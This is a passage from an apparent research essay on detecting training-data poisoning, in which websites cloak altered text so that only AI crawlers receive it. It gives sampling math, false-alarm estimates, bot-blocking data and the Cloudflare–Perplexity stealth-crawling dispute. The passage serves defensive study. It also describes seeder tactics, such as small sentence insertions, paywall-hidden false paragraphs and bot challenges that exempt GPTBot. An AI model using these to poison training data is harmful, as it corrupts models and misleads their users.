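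Visokay and colleagues took an average of ten pages per domain, which would be too many for the first pass of an audit. With 2 million fetches, an auditor could check ten pages on each of 200,000 domains. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's archive covered 33.1 million domains, so more than 99% of them would go unchecked, and the audit would probably miss a campaign on a single domain. It makes more sense to check fewer pages on more domains in the first pass and return only to suspicious sites.

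The crawler's operator can make the second fetch on the same day as the first. An outsider who relies on Common Crawl has to wait for the archive to be released. Common Crawl collected its August archive between 7 and 20 August and released it on the 24th, so an outsider who fetched the pages that day would have compared copies made 4 to 17 days apart. But the second visit should not follow within seconds of the first. If hardly anyone reads a page, the seeder could easily connect a visitor who arrives just after GPTBot with the crawler, and send that visitor the altered text too.

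Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses, would be a poor choice for these visits. In a 2016 study by Pham and colleagues, only 21% of 1.3 million sites responded over Tor, and fewer than a third of those responses were successful. The auditor should probably also use more than one network, because an audit has to get individual sites right. When Common Crawl tested which of the top million web hosts work over IPv6, it found that one location was enough to estimate the overall rate but wasn't reliable for 5,530 individual hosts.

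A second crawler copy of a page would also help, as it did for Wu and Davison. An operator can send its crawler back to the page. Outsiders can often find a second copy in an older archive, since about two thirds of the addresses in the August crawl had appeared in earlier crawls.

Search researchers compared links, layout and screenshots as well as words, but an audit of training data needs only the extracted text, because that is what a language model trains on. Suppose GPTBot's copy of a news article has 600 words, and 30 of them, in a list of other headlines, are missing from both of the visitor's copies, a difference of 5%. If GPTBot were instead served a false article about a politician in place of an ordinary one, the difference might be 80% or more.

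A careful seeder could change much less. Adding one 15-word sentence to the 600-word article would change it by about 2.5%, less than the change in the list of headlines, so a measure based on the amount of text would miss it. The auditor could instead have a language model read both versions and list any claims that appear only in the crawler's copy. This takes more computation per page but is much better suited to detecting what a seeder would do.

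### The chance of finding a campaign

Common Crawl's October 2026 archive contains 2.16 billion pages. Checking one page in a thousand, with two visits to each, would take 4.32 million fetches. Invernizzi and colleagues made over 7 million for a single study of search cloaking, so the amount of crawling is not a serious obstacle.

If every page has the same chance of selection, the sample will include at least one of a seeder's k pages with probability

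P(at least one) = 1 − 0.999^k

To detect an altered page, the comparison must both include it and flag it. Invernizzi and colleagues' classifier detected 82% of cloaked shops. The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that an audit would detect altered pages at the same rate and that its misses would be independent of each other.

| Altered pages in the archive | Chance that the sample includes at least one | Chance that the audit flags at least one |
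|---|---|---|
| 250 | 22% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 56% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 98% |

The last column is probably too optimistic for large campaigns. If one seeder altered all the pages in the same way, a method that missed one would probably miss most of the others too.

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents in the training set were enough to create a backdoor. A seeder who wants that many left after filtering has to get more pages into the crawl. FineWeb's rebuilt pipeline kept 13% of Poison Fountain's text. At that rate, the seeder would need about 1,900 pages in the archive, and the sample would have an 85% chance of including at least one of them.

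Sampling after filtering would be more efficient, because a page that the pipeline discards can't affect the model. The same pipeline kept 8.7% of unfiltered pages, which would be about 188 million pages of the October archive. A sample of the same size, 2.16 million pages, would then cover more than 1% of them, and the chance of including at least one of the 250 surviving documents would rise to 94%. The filtering would have to be quick, though, or the live pages would change in the meantime.

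False alarms are a bigger problem than the amount of crawling. If an audit wrongly flagged 0.9% of pages, as Invernizzi and colleagues' classifier did, it would raise about 19,000 false alarms among the 2.16 million sampled pages. A campaign of 1,000 pages would contribute one page to the sample on average, and reading the flagged pages in random order would be an impractical way to find it.

The fifth step of the procedure, checking more pages from the same site, is meant to reduce false alarms. Suppose the auditor checks 20 more pages from each flagged site and keeps the site under suspicion only if at least three of them also differ. If false alarms were independent, an honest site would stay under suspicion about 0.07% of the time. Even if all 19,000 false alarms came from different sites, about 14 of those sites would remain.

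Many false alarms are not independent. If one article on a newspaper's site is behind a paywall, most of the others probably are too, and the site will fail the second check as badly as a cloaked one. The second check is also weak against a seeder who alters only a few pages of a large site. If 1% of a site's pages are altered, there is an 82% chance that the 20 extra pages include none of them. A single page with an alarming difference is therefore worth inspecting, even if the rest of the site seems fine.

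The 0.9% figure may not apply to this audit either. It came from popular websites and a system that fetched each page 33 times, whereas this audit would cover the whole web with only a few copies of each page. The real rate could easily be several times higher.

On the other hand, a false alarm does less harm in a training data crawl than in search. A search engine that wrongly removes a shop from its results can ruin the business. Leaving an honest page out of a training set does little harm, and FineWeb's pipeline already discards more than nine pages in ten. The operator could also keep only the sentences that appear in both the crawler's copy and a visitor's copy. This would keep the free paragraphs of a paywalled article, and the operator would not have to decide whether anyone meant to deceive it.

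### Harmless differences

The most common false alarm will probably be a refusal, where the crawler gets an article and the auditor gets an error message or a puzzle to solve. When Pham and colleagues requested the same addresses under six names, 6.5% returned a different status code (the number a server uses to report success or the kind of failure) for at least one name. News sites did this most often, at 7.65%, and they are among the sites an auditor would most want to check.

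Using a real browser doesn't solve the problem. For *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 popular sites with four browser set-ups. The block rate was 15% for Chromium running without a visible window, a common way to automate it, and 7% for the other set-ups. Even at 7%, about 150,000 pages in the audit would return refusals, nearly eight times the 19,000 false alarms estimated above. The rate may be lower on small sites, which are less likely to pay for protection against bots.

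Refusals were also more common on sites behind certain companies, with a block rate of 37% for Cloudflare and 26% for Akamai, a similar company. An auditor who dropped all the refused pages would therefore know much less about those sites than about the rest of the web. Gundelach and colleagues read 81 papers based on automated browsing, and 83% of them did not discuss blocking.

*Beyond the Landing Page* (Sakib, Akram and colleagues, 2026) compared several crawlers on 2,000 popular websites. The crawlers met similar numbers of refusals on a site's first page, but on later pages refusals increased for browsers controlled by Playwright, a standard automation program. Faking the browser's technical details or simulating mouse movements did not help much, but switching to Patchright, a version of Playwright modified to hide signs of automation, largely solved the problem. These later refusals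 matter most when the auditor returns to a suspicious site for 20 more pages.

If a site refuses to show an auditor a page, the auditor can't assume the page is clean. A seeder could put a site behind a commercial bot challenge and make an exception for GPTBot, as an honest publisher might. People would pass the challenge and see the ordinary page, but the auditor's browser would never get a copy to compare.

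Sites can also refuse the crawler. Ansar, Sperotto and Holz (2025), in *Web Crawl Refusals*, searched Common Crawl's archive from late 2023 for explicit refusals and found them on about 800,000 sites, or 1.68% of the total. ModSecurity, a security program for web servers, produced the refusals on 70% of these sites, and 92% of those were with one hosting group, Newfold Digital, which blocked CCBot. These refusals should not affect the audit much, because Common Crawl stores unsuccessful responses separately and a sample of ordinary pages won't contain them.

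Ansar and colleagues' method could still help an auditor recognise refusals sent to the visitor. Sites use status codes inconsistently. For example, 40% of the sites that refused CCBot with the code for "too many requests" were refusing it permanently. The researchers therefore wrote 147 text patterns to match the wording of refusal messages. An auditor could run such patterns on the visitor's copies before making any comparisons.

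Apart from refusals, bot detection may not change much of the text. *Fingerprint surface-based detection of web bot detectors* (Jonker, Krumnow and Vlot, 2019) compared what people and bots saw on 108 sites whose code looked for automated browsers. It attributed differences on 29 of them to bot detection. Fifteen showed bots fewer advertisements, ten showed an error or no main page, four failed to load videos, two showed puzzles and two left out parts of the page. Missing advertisements and videos would hardly affect a comparison of extracted text. The sample is small and the browsers are old, so the proportions may be different today.

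Other harmless differences come from the site's own arrangements for bots and readers:

| Cause | The crawler's copy | An ordinary visitor's copy | How an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paywall | The whole article | The opening paragraphs | Get a subscriber's copy |
| Licence with an AI company | The text or extracts the company paid for | The public page | Look at the company's contracts |
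| Plain-text version for bots | The article without menus or design | The full web page | Compare only the main text |
| Regional version | The page for the crawler's country | The page for the visitor's country | Visit from the crawler's country |

The AI company can check licences more easily than an outsider can, because it knows which publishers it has contracts with. Plain-text versions should cause few false alarms if the conversion is faithful. An audit would rightly flag TIME's sponsored pages. Before acting on any difference, the auditor should repeat the test with a second program, as Lane did.

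Paywalls are harder to handle because a seeder can hide text behind them. With a normal paywall, the crawler's copy contains everything the visitor gets, followed by the rest of the article. An auditor might reasonably ignore that pattern, and a seeder could then put up a paywall and add false paragraphs to the part that only the crawler receives. Buying a subscription would expose this, but an auditor can't subscribe to every site in the sample. Keeping only the text that both copies contain would be cheaper and would remove the false paragraphs, but it would also remove the paywalled part of many honest articles.

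### The dispute over undeclared crawling

An audit works only if the site doesn't recognise the auditor, but crawlers that don't identify themselves risk being blocked. In August 2025 Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block what it called stealth crawling. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, sets out Cloudflare's evidence.

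Customers had complained that Perplexity could still get their content after they had blocked both of its declared bots. Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared bots. When it asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity described their content in detail. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked the declared bot, Perplexity returned with a bot that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used addresses that weren't on Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million such requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared bot. In the same test, ChatGPT's bot read robots.txt and stopped, and no other bot came in its place.

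Perplexity denied the accusation. A spokesperson called the research a "sales pitch" and said that the bot in question "isn't even ours", according to ITPro's *Perplexity hits back at Cloudflare amid claims of website 'stealth crawling'*. In a post quoted in TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, the company said that the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, which runs browsers in the cloud for many customers, and that Perplexity itself made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service. It also argued that it fetches pages because users ask for them, and that this is different from crawling.

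Perplexity's explanation could be right about the volume, since Cloudflare identified the traffic by its technical characteristics and might have attributed other customers' requests to Perplexity. The explanation is less convincing about the test sites, because Perplexity described what was on them when hardly anyone else knew the domains existed. Perplexity says it sometimes used BrowserBase, so both companies could be partly right. Cloudflare sells bot blocking, as Perplexity's complaint implies, but that doesn't explain the result from the test sites.

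*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* found that some AI chatbots besides Perplexity also fetch pages with generic user-agent strings, which contain no recognisable name.

A small audit would differ from what Cloudflare described. It would fetch only pages that the site had already given to the same company's crawler, so it would not bypass a refusal. It would use the second copy to check the first, and could then delete the second copy. It would also make far fewer requests. Two visits to each of 2.16 million pages, spread over a month, come to 144,000 requests a day, or about 2% to 5% of the traffic that Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity.

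A disguised audit would still break Cloudflare's rules. Corral and colleagues say that a well-behaved bot identifies itself honestly, publishes its addresses or signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and doesn't use stealth to avoid detection. They make no exception for small crawls or good purposes. An AI company caught running a disguised audit could lose its declared crawler's verified status and, as a result, access to many sites. That risk alone might explain why no company has announced one.

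Obeying robots.txt is also complicated, because the file sets rules for bots by name and a disguised visitor doesn't give one. The strict solution would be to follow the rules for unnamed bots, but a seeder could then keep the auditor out by allowing GPTBot and banning all other bots. The auditor could instead follow the rules for the crawler it is checking. That seems fair to the site's owner, who already allows that company to fetch the page, although the owner might object that the permission was for a visitor that gives its name.

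A company that prefers the strict rule could treat pages it isn't allowed to check as unverified, and perhaps leave them out of the training set when they contain unusual claims. Leaving out every unverified page would lose a lot of legitimate data, because many honest publishers ban unknown bots.

The operator could be partly open without ruining the audit. It could announce that it makes unidentified spot checks, explain how to complain, and wait a month before publishing the IP addresses it used, so that site owners could find the visits in their records. It would need new addresses for each check, but a seeder would learn the old ones too late to use them. The operator should also leave out the search terms and advertisement downloads that caused complaints about Microsoft's disguised bot.

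### Checks that need no disguise

An AI company could first compare its crawler's copies with those of another openly identified crawler. OpenAI, for instance, could check GPTBot's copies against Common Crawl's archive. If a seeder sent the altered article only to GPTBot, Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, would have the ordinary version, and nobody would need to revisit the site. This takes very little work for pages that both crawlers fetched at about the same time. It fails if the seeder sends the altered text to every AI crawler, which may be the more natural choice.

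Independent web archives, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, could help in that case. They collect pages for people to read, so a seeder would want them to have the public version. But an archive may have no copy of an obscure page, or only one from another year, and sites can block archives too.

Volunteers' browsers would give the most reliable view of what people see. Duan and colleagues built their cloaking detector on this principle, and a volunteer's visit involves no disguise because it comes from a person. Sakib and colleagues paid 26 people $10 each to browse with an extension that recorded technical data about the pages, and collected data on 4,353 pages. At that rate, about 120 people could check all 19,000 false alarms from the audit for around $1,200. Sakib's participants cleared their browsing data first. Doing the same here would reduce personalised differences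 and keep the volunteers' accounts out of the comparison.

Volunteers are less suitable for the first pass. Covering 2.16 million pages at the same rate would take about 13,000 people, and if they only recorded pages they visited anyway, they would miss pages that nobody reads. A seeder can put altered text on those pages because only the crawler needs to visit them. Sending volunteers to a fixed list of addresses would solve that problem, but a sudden visit to a page without readers might make the seeder suspicious.

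Cloudflare already relays both copies, so it could compare them without visiting any site. This would avoid the argument about disguise. The comparison would cover only Cloudflare's customers, though, and they might object to the company inspecting their pages for AI developers.

Comparing Common Crawl's stored pages with the live web could become easier for outsiders. Common Crawl says that browsers can now fetch its data directly, so people can build "diff tools" as simple web pages that show the differences between two copies. A journalist or a politician could then check a suspicious address without special software or an AI company's help. Such a tool would still miss text that a site sends only to GPTBot.

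None of these checks can find false text that a site shows to everyone, because all the copies match. At the rate Graf and colleagues measured, about 73 million pages in October's archive would have comments. A false claim in any of them would pass a comparison crawl, as would everything on the Pravda network's sites. Finding such text requires information about the claim or its publisher. People sometimes publish this information, as with the decoy sites disclosed on Reddit, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI developers watch for such posts.
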